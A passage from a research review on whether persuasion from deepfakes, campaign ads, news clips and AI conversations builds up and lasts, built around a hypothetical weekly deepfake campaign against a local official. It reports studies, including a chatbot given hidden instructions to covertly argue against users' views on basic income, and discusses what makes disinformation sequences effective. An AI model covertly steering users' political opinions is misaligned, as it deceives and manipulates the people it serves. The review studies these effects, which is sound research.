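The reasons for doubt also differed. Viewers of the implausible deepfakes tended to mention signs of manipulation (41.8%) or a mismatch with Pelosi's known opinions (47.1%). For the plausible deepfake, those figures were 15.6% and 5.8%, and the most common doubt was about Pelosi's sincerity (40.0%). One viewer thought she looked "like she was saying this under duress". Viewers who doubted her sincerity took the recording as real and thought less of her. Some would probably have said the same about a genuine speech.

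Viewers of the implausible deepfakes noticed flaws in the footage far more often, although the technique was the same. The strange words seem to have made them look harder. If so, viewers could miss technical faults in a mild clip of Cole that they would notice in a fake confession.

These results support one half of the argument for small steps, that people more easily accept a modest departure from what they expect. They do not test the other half, that accepting a modest departure makes the next one acceptable, because nobody saw the plausible deepfake first and an implausible one later. The plausible message also was not a milder version of the implausible ones. Unlike an attack on one's own party, a call for cooperation is harmless, so the extra damage may come from what Pelosi seemed to say rather than from how far it was from her record.

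The toy model assumes that a clip Ana rejects has no effect, which conflicts with the trade-off between credibility and damage. That assumption may be fair for her belief that Cole steers contracts, but it fits her attitude to him less well. Pelosi's supporters reacted most strongly to the deepfake about the Capitol riot, although social judgment theory predicts that they would resist it most. Starting gently might therefore help a campaign that wants people to accept a particular accusation, but it might not help one that wants them to dislike Cole.

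It is unclear whether plausible deepfakes also gain more from repetition than implausible ones. The contrast between the repeated images and the repeated Pelosi deepfake suggests they might, but those two experiments differed in almost every other way. To find out, a study would have to repeat plausible and implausible deepfakes in the same experiment.

Ana may also know too little about Cole to find a confession out of character, and might then believe it the first time. Gradual steps would be most useful against people who know the target well. If Sherif is right about commitment, those of them who like the target would also be the quickest to reject a step that was slightly too large.

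### Sequences that become more extreme

One experiment has tested sequences of increasingly extreme videos, although it used real videos rather than deepfakes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether YouTube could radicalise people by recommending ever more extreme content. They found that its actual recommendations did not become more extreme, so they built such sequences themselves. In May 2024, they recruited 1,032 Americans to watch videos about the minimum wage. Liberals and conservatives watched videos that supported their own side, and moderates watched videos from one side or the other. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sequence that became more extreme or one that stayed at a constant level.

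Sequences that became more extreme did not change attitudes more than constant ones, whether participants were liberal, conservative or moderate. Moderates did shift modestly towards the side they had watched, so the videos could persuade. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, so inattention is unlikely to explain the result. The lack of difference between the sequences is the most direct evidence against the idea that increasing extremity makes a sequence more persuasive.

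The test was narrow, however. Participants watched everything in a single session, whereas Ana's clips give her a week to get used to each step. Liberals and conservatives saw videos that supported their own side, so the first videos may have been too close to their views to move them. The study also compared escalating sequences with constant ones, so it does not show how gradual escalation compares with a single abrupt jump. Liu and colleagues caution that they cannot rule out effects from longer exposure or among a small group of susceptible people.

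### What happens when advertisers repeat themselves

Even if every step is small enough, people can tire of a message, which advertising researchers call wear-out. *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?* summarises a 1979 experiment by John Cacioppo and Richard Petty, in which 193 students heard an argument for more university funding one, three or five times. Agreement was highest after three hearings and lower after five.

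The students also listed their thoughts. They reported fewer negative thoughts at three hearings and more again at five. The number of arguments they remembered was almost unrelated to how far they had changed their minds. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that moderate repetition gives people time to see the merits of an argument, but that with further repetition people become bored or feel pushed, and start to argue back.

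This seems to conflict with the trivia experiments, in which truth ratings kept rising slowly up to 27 showings. But the funding message, unlike trivia, was obviously meant to persuade, and people heard it five times in one sitting. Weekly clips would probably take longer to lose their effect.

Varying a message may delay wear-out. *Predicting the Effectiveness of Different Strategies of Advertising Variation* (Schumann, Petty and Clemons, 1990) compared changing only an advertisement's look (cosmetic variation) with changing only its argument (substantive variation). The researchers expected cosmetic variation to help when people had little reason to think about the product, since they would then respond mostly to surface features, and substantive variation to help when people were thinking carefully.

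Both experiments used slide shows with advertisements for an invented pen, the Omega 3. To make the pen matter to some students, the researchers told them they could choose a free pen afterwards and that the Omega 3 would soon be on sale in their city. The other students expected a different free product, such as mouthwash, and believed the pen would be sold only on the East Coast. Students then rated how much they liked the pen from −4 to 4.

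In the first experiment, with 294 students, the advertisements gave the same six arguments in slightly different words but changed the layout, the typeface and the person endorsing the pen. Among students who did not expect to choose a pen, those who saw four different versions rated it 2.10, and those who saw one version four times rated it 0.93. The varied advertisements kept their liking about where it was after a single advertisement, while exact repetition lowered it. After eight showings, the ratings were 1.38 for varied advertisements and 1.03 for identical ones, too close to tell apart. Students who expected to choose a pen responded no differently to varied and identical advertisements.

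The second experiment, with 200 students, kept the picture and layout the same and changed the arguments. This time, the students who expected to choose a pen responded to variation. After three showings, they rated the pen 2.55 if the arguments had changed and 1.80 if they had not, a marginally significant difference with 20 students in each group. After five showings, the advantage was again too small to be reliable.

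Changing more things at once does not necessarily help. *Ad and Brand Evaluations in a Competitive Processing Context* (Chang, 2005) found that people responded better to advertisements that varied in one way than to those that varied in two, when no rival's advertisement was present. The pattern changed when there was a rival, which matters for Ana because she also reads the local paper.

If these results carried over to Cole, the kind of variation that helped would depend on how much Ana cares about the issue. If she has no interest in building contracts, new settings and camera angles might keep her from tiring of the same accusation. If her brother had lost a contract to Cole's supposed friend, new details would matter more. But all the advertisements in these studies argued for the same conclusion, that the pen was good, so the results don't show whether making the claim bolder each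 time would persuade people.

Repetition could also be riskier for a campaign when viewers care about the subject. Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004), in *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*, tested whether people distinguished strong arguments from weak ones, a sign that they were thinking about the content. Repetition made people distinguish more sharply when the topic mattered to them and less sharply when it didn't. A resident with a stake in the contracts might therefore notice by the sixth clip that no invoice or witness has appeared, while an indifferent one might only find the story familiar.

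### Whether the new attitude survives an attack

Two campaigns can look equally successful but leave people with attitudes of different strength. In *Advertising Repetition and Variation Strategies* (1994), Haugtvedt, Schumann and colleagues first showed that different kinds of variation can produce equally favourable attitudes on different foundations. In a second study, the attitudes also lasted equally long and people held them with equal confidence, but the kind of variation affected how well they resisted an opposing message. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that attitudes people reach by thinking about arguments resist such messages better than those based on surface features.

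Repetition itself can strengthen an attitude. Berger et al. (1989) found that people were more confident in attitudes formed from repeated advertisements than in those formed from a single one, and that the attitudes formed from repetition came to mind more easily and predicted behaviour better. If twelve clips left Ana with the same rating as one shocking clip, a fact-check or a denial from Cole might still be less likely to change her mind. This extrapolates from product advertisements, which people know to be advertisements, to fake political recordings presented as evidence.

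### Varying a message without losing its meaning

An escalating campaign loses some of the benefit of repeating one meaning (gist repetition), because its early clips do not yet make the accusation. Cosmetic variation keeps that benefit because the setting changes but the claim stays the same.

Under the logarithmic curve used earlier for Ana's case, twelve clips that all made the accusation would raise her rating by roughly 0.37 points on the five-point scale. If only the last three made it, repetition would add roughly 0.2 points. Escalation would be worthwhile only if the first nine clips made up the difference by bringing the accusation within the range she would accept. Whether they could do so depends again on w. Someone who finds the accusation believable from the start needs no preparation, so the milder clips would probably add little.

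The conflict is weaker for vaguer beliefs. All twelve clips, from the grumble to the confession, suggest that something is wrong with how Cole handles contracts, so the series repeats one general message while its details change, much like ads that give new arguments for the same pen. A gradual series might therefore be better at creating a general suspicion of Cole than at convincing people of any particular crime. After the three months, Ana could be unsure whether he ever favoured a friend but fairly sure that he can't be trusted with money.

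## How long does a change of mind last?

Ana sees a new clip of Cole about once a week, so whether her suspicion builds up depends on how much of it remains when she sees the next one. The fourth claim, that the movements add up, therefore depends on how long a change of mind lasts, as does the fifth, that the result lasts. Nobody appears to have measured this for a series of changing deepfakes, but researchers have measured it for campaign advertisements, opinion articles, news clips and conversations with AI.

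### How forgetting limits what can add up

Suppose that every clip adds the same amount, e, to Ana's belief, and that a share r of whatever shift she has built up survives to the following week. After the first clip her shift is e. After the second it is e + er, because she has lost part of the first. After the third it is e + er + er², and so on. The total grows more slowly each week and levels off at

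e/(1 − r).

At that level, she forgets exactly as much between clips as the next clip adds. If e is 0.05 SD, or 0.06 points on the five-point scale from earlier, the result depends heavily on r:

| Share surviving each week | After 12 clips | Ceiling | 8 weeks after the 12th clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.0004 SD (0.4% remains) |
| r = 0.9 | 0.36 SD | 0.50 SD | 0.15 SD (43% remains) |

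If r is 0.5, Ana has almost reached the ceiling after five clips, so a longer campaign would add little. If r is 0.9, she is 72% of the way to the ceiling after twelve clips, and further clips would still move her.

The formula assumes that every clip has the same effect, although each further repetition seems to have less effect and people may tire of a message. It also assumes that people forget at a constant rate, but in the trivia experiments they forgot quickly at first and more slowly later. About 40% of the effect of one repetition remained after a week. At a constant rate, only 2% or 3% would have remained after a month, but 21% did. No single value of r fits this pattern, so a measurement from the first week is little help in predicting how much of the effect will remain in the tenth.

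### Campaign advertisements

The strongest evidence on advertising comes from the opening months of the 2006 race for governor of Texas. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, randomly chose when the incumbent's television advertising would start in each media market and how much would air. The campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio, and the researchers tracked opinion with a telephone poll. J-PAL's summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, calls the effects strong but short-lived. About ten viewings per household in a week raised the incumbent's support by roughly five percentage points, but the researchers found no sign that the gain lasted into the following week. In the formula, r would be close to zero, so a twelve-week campaign would end with about the same effect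 as a one-week campaign.

In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) estimated more precisely how fast the effects of campaign advertisements fade. They matched about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign with the advertisements that had run in each person's media market up to the day of the interview. Because pollsters interviewed different people every day, the researchers could compare the effects of the previous day's advertisements with those of advertisements from weeks before. An advertisement lost half its effect after about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, it lost half within one or two days, and the researchers found no lasting effect.

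These estimates depend on the curve that researchers fit to the data. For the presidential race, the estimated half-life ranged from two to eleven days, depending on the curve. The curves that fitted best fell steeply and then flattened, with between 5% and 10% of the effect remaining after six weeks.

Campaigns advertise most where they expect a close result, so these advertisements were not randomly assigned. Hill and colleagues adjusted for differences between places and weeks, and separately examined people who said they watched no television news. Advertising had no detectable effect on that group, as expected if the advertisements, rather than other campaign activity, had influenced everyone else.

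The slow part of the decay curve matters when advertising is continuous. Hill and colleagues simulated a presidential race in which viewers saw two ads a day from one candidate and one a day from the other for six weeks. The first candidate gained 2.9 percentage points by election day, and about half of that gain came from ads shown in the first five weeks.

A small change to the formula shows why. Suppose that 0.04 SD of each clip's 0.05 SD effect disappears within a week and the other 0.01 SD is permanent. After twelve clips, Ana would be 0.16 SD above where she started, and two months later she would still be 0.12 SD above it. She would keep 75% of the shift from twelve clips but only 20% of the shift from a single clip. If people do keep a small part of each clip's effect permanently, experiments with one exposure will make the effects of long campaigns look less durable than they are.

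Cole is a local official, so the results for lower-level races may apply better to his case. Advertisements in those races had about five times the effect of presidential ones on the day people saw them, but their effect disappeared faster. A large immediate effect is therefore weak evidence that a change will last.

A short-lived change can still affect what people do. Hill and colleagues also compared advertising with the vote in each county in 2000 and found that a viewing on the day before the election had about 28 times the effect of one in the previous six weeks. They conclude that in lower races advertising wins votes only temporarily. If Cole's case is similar, a clip would do him the most damage in the last days before an election, and a series spread over three months would have little advantage over a burst at the end.

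### Opinion articles, news clips and repeated messages

The effects of written arguments seem to last longer than those of advertisements. In 2018, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby published a study of newspaper opinion articles on subjects such as a flat tax and the railway company Amtrak. The corrected sample, given in *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, was 3,571 people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and 2,181 people whom the researchers classed as elites. A single article moved opinion on its subject by an average of 0.52 SD in the first group and 0.28 SD in the second. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the effect faded in ten days and the rest remained after a month.

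Baum and colleagues ran three experiments on partisan news, one of which used video. In that experiment, people watched a short Fox News clip against breaking up the big technology companies, an MSNBC clip in favour, or a cooking clip. The Fox viewers then wanted to break up an average of 0.31 fewer companies than the cooking viewers. A week later the gap was 0.11 (37% of its original size) and no longer reliably different from zero. The MSNBC clip raised the number by 0.49, and 0.23 of that (47%) remained after a week.

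The other results were less regular. A Fox article against legalising marijuana had an effect of 0.13 SD at first and 0.21 SD two weeks later, while the effect of a Fox article on technology companies had almost vanished after a week. These estimates are imprecise, so the increase in the marijuana effect is more likely to be noise than opinions hardening on their own. Between a third and two thirds of participants also dropped out, although dropping out was not related to which item they had seen.

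Baum and colleagues also tried to measure accumulation directly by comparing people who read partisan articles in two successive weeks with people who read one only in the second week. The result was almost uninformative. For Fox, the effect of two articles could have been anything from five times that of one article in the wrong direction to nearly six times in the right direction. They calculated that a simpler experiment with three groups would need more than 12,000 people to distinguish the effect of two articles from that of one, even if the second article moved people as much as the first. This largely explains why direct evidence on the fourth claim is so scarce.

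The best direct test so far is *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a five-wave panel experiment with 2,588 people. Participants saw either one persuasive message about climate change or three, spaced two days or a week apart. A week after the last message, people who had seen one had kept 32% of the effect and people who had seen three had kept 83%. But three messages did not persuade people more than one did, and by eight weeks the difference in durability had disappeared, with only 6% to 8% of people still persuaded.

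This fits neither version of the formula well. If each weekly message had added the same amount and 32% had survived each week, the third message should have left people 42% further from their starting point than the first did. Instead, the later messages seem to have restored the lost effect and slowed its next decline. If people had permanently kept a small part of each message's effect, those who saw three should also have been ahead after eight weeks. Three messages are far fewer than twelve, and the researchers could have missed a small difference, but for now the result is evidence against lasting accumulation. It suggests that a weekly series could maintain Ana's suspicion without making it much stronger, and that the suspicion would fade after the series ended.

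### Conversations with AI

Some of the most durable changes on record come from conversations with chatbots. In the conspiracy theory study mentioned earlier (Costello and colleagues, 2024), the reduction in belief lasted at least two months. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, followed people for one month. That research covered 19 AI models, more than 700 political issues and over 76,000 participants, according to *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute.

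A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), followed people for much longer. Participants discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. Some of the human persuaders were champion debaters or professional canvassers. Right after the conversation, the AI had moved people by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale and the humans had moved them by 7.3. In September 2026, five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the humans' to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

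Changes in behaviour lasted no better. In a separate experiment by the same team, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity when the AI tried to persuade them than when canvassers did. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an eight-week chatbot trial and a side experiment, which found an effect of 0.10 SD three weeks after a conversation. In a 400-person experiment, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested a conversation that encouraged people to reflect on whether they might be wrong. Intellectual humility scores rose by about 0.4 SD more in the group that had this conversation than in the comparison group, and the full gain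 remained after 14 days. This result is unusual, and it concerns how people see their own thinking, not what they believe about the world.

| Message | Time since exposure | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Television advertisements, governor's race | 1 week | None detected |
| Television advertisements, presidential race | 6 weeks | 5% to 10% |
| Video clips on technology companies | 1 week | 37% and 47% |
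| One message on climate change | 1 week | 32% |
| Three messages on climate change | 1 week | 83% |
| Opinion articles | 10 days to 1 month | About half |
| AI conversation on intellectual humility | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| AI conversation on policy | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Human conversation on policy | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

The formula cannot be applied directly to the longer intervals. If people forgot at a constant rate, keeping 14% of the effect after ten months would mean keeping about 96% of it from each week to the next, and the ceiling would be more than twenty times the effect of one exposure. Much more likely, most of the effect disappeared in the first weeks and a small part lingered.

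For Ana, the one-week figures for single messages are more useful. Between none and about half of a message's effect remains after a week, which would put the ceiling at no more than twice the effect of a single clip, plus whatever small part fades slowly. The repeated Pelosi deepfake fits this range, since most of the harm to her reputation was gone within a week.

### Why some changes last

An effect may fade partly because some people never changed their minds. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes two reasons why an effect might shrink after an experiment. People may forget the information, or they may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted and feel no such pressure later. Suppose an article seems to move a group by 0.30 SD, but half of that comes from this pressure. If only the other 0.15 SD remains ten days later, the researchers will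 report that half of the effect has faded, although none of the real change has. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this pressure is a poor explanation for what remains after several months.

How much people think about a message probably matters more. Hill and colleagues draw on a distinction between two ways of forming an opinion:

- Some people adjust a running judgement as each message arrives and store the result, so the judgement can outlive their memory of the message.
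- Others form an opinion only when someone asks for it, from whatever comes to mind, and the opinion lasts only as long as those memories do.

Few people think hard about political advertising, so Hill and colleagues expected a large effect that fades quickly and a small one that lasts, and that is roughly what they found. People also tend to care less about lower-level races, which could explain why advertisements in those races had larger but briefer effects. In an online experiment on urban growth that they describe, strong arguments changed opinions, but most of the change was gone 21 days later. It lasted only among the small group who scored highest on a test of how much they like to think things through.

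Two other experiments in their review show what might happen when information arrives in instalments. In one, people read a list of a fictional candidate's positions in one sitting, and their later opinion reflected the whole list, including positions they had forgotten. In the other, the political scientist Mitchell gave people one new position a week for several weeks. Each week's position dominated their opinion and overrode the earlier ones, and they did not use the running judgement they had kept.

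The second experiment looks more like Ana's three months than anything else in this research. If she behaves the same way, her opinion in the last week will mostly reflect the confession, and the eleven clips before it will have had little effect. Those clips might still matter later if she falls back on her running judgement once the clips stop arriving, but Mitchell's result doesn't show whether that happens.

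New information may also help a change last, because opinion articles and AI conversations give people reasons that they can recall later, which a 30-second advertisement may not. The evidence for this is indirect. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so false information can apparently persuade people as true information does. These results cover only how far people moved at first, and no study here varied the amount of information and then tracked how quickly the effect faded.

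A clip of Cole falls somewhere in between. It contains few arguments, but it gives Ana what looks like a new fact about him, which she may remember more easily than a slogan.

Competing messages can weaken a change of mind, and a steady supply of similar ones can sustain it. Hill and colleagues cite research in which reports of American casualties in Iraq lowered support for the war, and about half of the drop disappeared within 30 days. They suggest that an effect can become long-term when the messages behind it never stop, as with wartime propaganda or constant argument between parties. On this account, Ana's suspicion would fade faster if the local paper kept reporting on how the town awards its contracts. But Cole is a minor figure, so she might hear little else about him to counter the clips.

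### When a discredited message gains influence

Persuasion occasionally grows with time. During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues compared American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with soldiers who had not. The two groups' opinions differed more after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland called this delayed increase the sleeper effect.

Psychologists came to expect a convincing message to gain influence over time when people receive it with a reason to distrust it, such as an unreliable source. At first, that reason makes the message less persuasive. Weeks later, people may remember the message but no longer connect it with the reason for distrust, so it becomes more persuasive. In the formula, r would be above 1 for a while.

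*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) described the sleeper effect as notoriously difficult to obtain or replicate, and reported a long series of experiments to find out when it occurs. The effect appeared mostly when people received the message before learning the reason to distrust it.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 sets of data and compared how agreement changed between an immediate test and a later one, usually a few weeks apart:

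| What people received | Change in agreement over time |
|---|---|
| Message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 SD |
| Message alone | −0.11 SD |
| Message with a reason to distrust it | +0.08 SD |
| No message | +0.08 SD |

On average there was no sleeper effect in the strict sense, because agreement with the message grew no more among people who had a reason to distrust it than among people who never saw it. There was a weaker version of the effect, because trusted messages lost influence over time and distrusted ones did not. The distrusted messages had also persuaded people from the start. Right after reading them, people agreed with them 0.19 SD more than people who had read nothing.

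The strict effect did appear when people learned the reason for distrust after the message and were able and motivated to think about the message, because the subject mattered to them, they already knew something about it, or they had encountered the message more than once. In these conditions, agreement rose by 0.25 SD. The increase was larger when the reason for distrust had at first cancelled the message's effect, and smaller when more people still remembered that reason later. Most of these studies were small, with about 27 people in a typical group, and nearly nine in ten used university students.

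People often learn about a fake under similar conditions. Ana watches a clip and only afterwards reads that it is fake. If she cares about the contracts and has seen several similar clips, she is the kind of person in whom Kumkale and Albarracín found the effect. The risk should be lower if she reads a label before the clip starts. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same reasoning to warnings on false news, which helped readers only briefly. Someone who later sees the same story without its warning might believe it again.

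Experiments with deepfakes have so far offered little support for a sleeper effect, but they were not good tests of it. Fact-checks of the Pelosi deepfake did not repair her reputation, so there was no suppressed effect to emerge later. The Irish experiment with invented scandals found no lasting change in belief after a week, but most participants still recognised the story as fake. A sleeper effect is least likely when people remember why they should not believe something.

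## What does long exposure do outside the laboratory?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided what people saw and made sure they saw it. Field studies follow people for weeks, months or years while they use media in roughly their usual way. They can therefore bear on all five claims at once, from whether messages reach people to whether any change lasts, though they often cannot show which claim failed. The field studies described here used chatbots, cable news, social media posts and television in general, and none used deepfakes.

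### A chatbot with a hidden purpose

The closest existing test of Ana's three months is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, a voice mode and a phone version, and found users by emailing nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For about four weeks, participants did small paid tasks with the chatbot, such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks, starting on 5 August 2026:

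- 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- 632 people also used the chatbot without the instructions, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

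The hidden instructions allowed the chatbot to mention basic income only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty, and then only once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. It gets little attention from elected officials, has some appeal in both parties and comes up naturally in talk about money.

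They measured opinion with three questions, and the table shows how far people moved towards the side the chatbot argued.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

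One open conversation changed people's views about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The effect of hidden persuasion was only just distinguishable from zero, and the one-point change in support was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Where the persuasion was lost

Much of the planned persuasion did not take place. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics to the home page for all three groups. By the end, 40% of the hidden-persuasion group had still never encountered the subject. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of that group's conversations and argued the assigned side in only about half of those. On average, each person had 1.2 conversations in eight weeks in which the chatbot argued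 that side.

Rarity does not explain everything. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those additional people, their views moved by about 0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.07 SD, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks are probably a weak form of persuasion. In a typical conversation that raised the subject, the sentences naming basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

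Velez and colleagues also checked whether their AI models were simply bad at persuading people. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, a single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with the other, so both could persuade people on that topic.

The direction of the argument mattered a little. The effect was 0.057 SD among opponents of basic income and 0.022 SD among supporters. The chatbot worked in praise of the policy more easily than criticism, and it often conceded the policy's benefits before criticising it. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and both effects are small, so the difference is only suggestive.

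### Whether the effect built up

Every week, participants answered one of the three questions about basic income. The weekly estimates of the gap between the groups ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none was distinguishable from zero. If the effect had been building, the gap should have widened.

The researchers also tested whether people exposed to more of the persuasion moved further. They took each person's conversations from the first four weeks, replayed them to a chatbot with the hidden instructions, and counted how often it would have raised basic income. They used this count rather than how often people had actually talked about basic income, because people who talk about it more are probably more interested in economics to begin with. The third of participants with the highest counts went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with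 the lowest, but their views moved no further.

Both results count against a strong build-up, but neither analysis was precise enough to detect a weak one. If each persuasive conversation had the same effect, and 1.2 conversations produced a shift of 0.034 SD, then each added about 0.03 SD. The top third had about one more conversation than the bottom third, so they should have shifted about 0.03 SD more, which is smaller than the uncertainty in that comparison. The weekly estimates had margins of error of nearly 0.04 SD each, so they could not have revealed a slow climb from zero to 0.034 SD, though they would have revealed a climb to 0.1 SD.

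There is also weak evidence that people forgot quickly. The effect was 0.10 SD among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 SD among those who had one in the previous seven days. We would expect this if the effect of each remark faded within days. If it did, then by the accumulation formula from the previous section, repeated remarks could never have much more effect than a single one. But people with recent openings may differ from the others in other ways, since the timing of conversations about money was not randomized.

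People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely than the comparison group to say that the service seemed to be trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it and used it as much as everyone else. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company wanting larger effects would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and that users and outside auditors would then be more likely to notice. They add that even an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

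### The side experiment on social media

In July, before the main experiment began, the same researchers ran a smaller test on another subject. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health, and for the others it gave a balanced account. This was much closer to an open conversation, because everyone had a reason to talk about the subject. Surveys over the following weeks tracked how the difference between the two groups faded:

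| Time since the first survey | Difference | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 SD | 100% |
| 3 weeks | 0.10 SD | 58% |
| 5 weeks | 0.06 SD | 36% |
| 6 weeks | 0.07 SD | 39% |
| 7 weeks | 0.08 SD | 48% |
| 8 weeks | 0.06 SD | 35% |
| 9 weeks | 0.03 SD | 16% |

More than half the effect remained after three weeks, a slower decline than in the studies of advertisements and news clips. About a third remained after eight weeks, and by nine weeks the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The small rises in the middle are well within the margin of error.

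The effect lasted longer on some of the five questions than on others. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was still about 0.1 SD lower after eight weeks, while opinions on banning social media for under-16s never changed reliably. A belief about what experts think seems to have shifted more durably than an attitude to a policy. If that pattern held for Ana, she might keep a vague belief that well-informed people consider Cole corrupt after her dislike of him had faded. But the researchers had not planned this test in advance, and one question out of five can stand out by chance.

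The main experiment did not measure how long its effects lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned to do this with another survey four weeks after it ended, but cancelled the survey because the initial effect was so small.

### From a chatbot to a video feed

The hidden persuasion failed mainly because a chatbot mostly has to wait for its user to bring up a related subject. A feed does not, and Ana's showed her the clips of Cole although she had never asked about building contracts. The finding that 40% of people never encountered the message is therefore weak evidence about the first claim for video. Play counts for Stolen Faces also suggest that a recommendation system can show political videos to people who follow none of the accounts.

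Two other differences suggest that the clips would have a larger effect than the chatbot's remarks. Each clip is entirely about Cole, while the chatbot made its remarks in passing, during conversations about something else. People can also judge basic income for themselves, whereas Ana knows little about Cole and cannot easily check what he said in private.

Other differences favored the chatbot. Its users had come to trust it over four weeks, and it had information about which side each person was on. Participants also earned money for holding at least ten conversations a week, while Ana can scroll past a clip within a second. So the experiment is most relevant to the third and fourth claims, that a small nudge moves people and that nudges add up, and it casts doubt on the third.

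An experiment closer to a video feed gave people more exposure and had a different result. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to start following five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube between August and December 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each person creators who were mostly political, mostly apolitical or entirely non-political, and randomly chose which people to pay for following them. The experiment had 4,716 participants, according to Gizmodo's *Non-Political Creators Have Outsized Influence on Audiences' Politics, Study Finds*. People paid to follow the mostly political or mostly apolitical creators took more liberal positions on policy around the time of the election.

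Months of video can evidently shift young adults' views, at least while the videos are still arriving. But the creators were real people with consistent views, whom followers could come to like, and that is hard to imitate with a set of stolen faces. The influence of creators who seldom discuss politics is still relevant, because the Stolen Faces network took its footage from people such as Ashley Hetherington, whose original video was about dating. Viewers may judge a political claim less critically if it seems to come from someone with no political agenda.

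### Four weekly conversations in Italy

Another project, *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), took repeated measurements from Italian adults who argued with one of four AI models in four weekly conversations in the spring of 2025. Each person kept the same model throughout and discussed one subject, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. They began each conversation by writing at least 50 words, and the AI gave replies of about 100 words over ten rounds. The AI had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the person's arguments and never let them change the subject.

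After each conversation, participants in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. Most people who were highly convinced at the start stayed that way for four weeks. A typical answer moved about ten points from one week to the next, and people rarely jumped from one end of the scale to the other. Yet many of the same people reported that the conversation had changed their opinion a good deal, often rating the change between 60 and 90.

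To reconcile these answers, Carrillo and colleagues favour the explanation that people felt influenced without giving up their position. The question's wording may also explain them. Participants wrote out their opening arguments anew each week, so "initial arguments" could mean the ones from the first week or the ones from half an hour earlier. If someone's views drifted a little every week and they rated their conviction in that day's version, they could answer 90 four times while their position changed considerably.

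A more basic limitation for studying drift is that every participant talked to an AI. Without a comparison group that did not, there is no way to know how far participants' answers would have moved anyway. Participants also gave their first ratings after the first conversation, so the baseline already includes any effect of that conversation. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 770 (29%) are in the final data, and they were probably more patient and more interested than the rest.

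The claim in the paper's title, that AI can persuade only susceptible people, is therefore stronger than the data allow. People who trusted AI more reported more change of opinion, as did people who were more agreeable or extraverted. These results help identify who feels persuaded, but people who trust AI may simply be more willing to credit it with influence. Most of the variation in reported change also remained unexplained, even with dozens of personal and conversational details in the model. The four weeks of data do show that repeated argument does not easily change a firm opinion.

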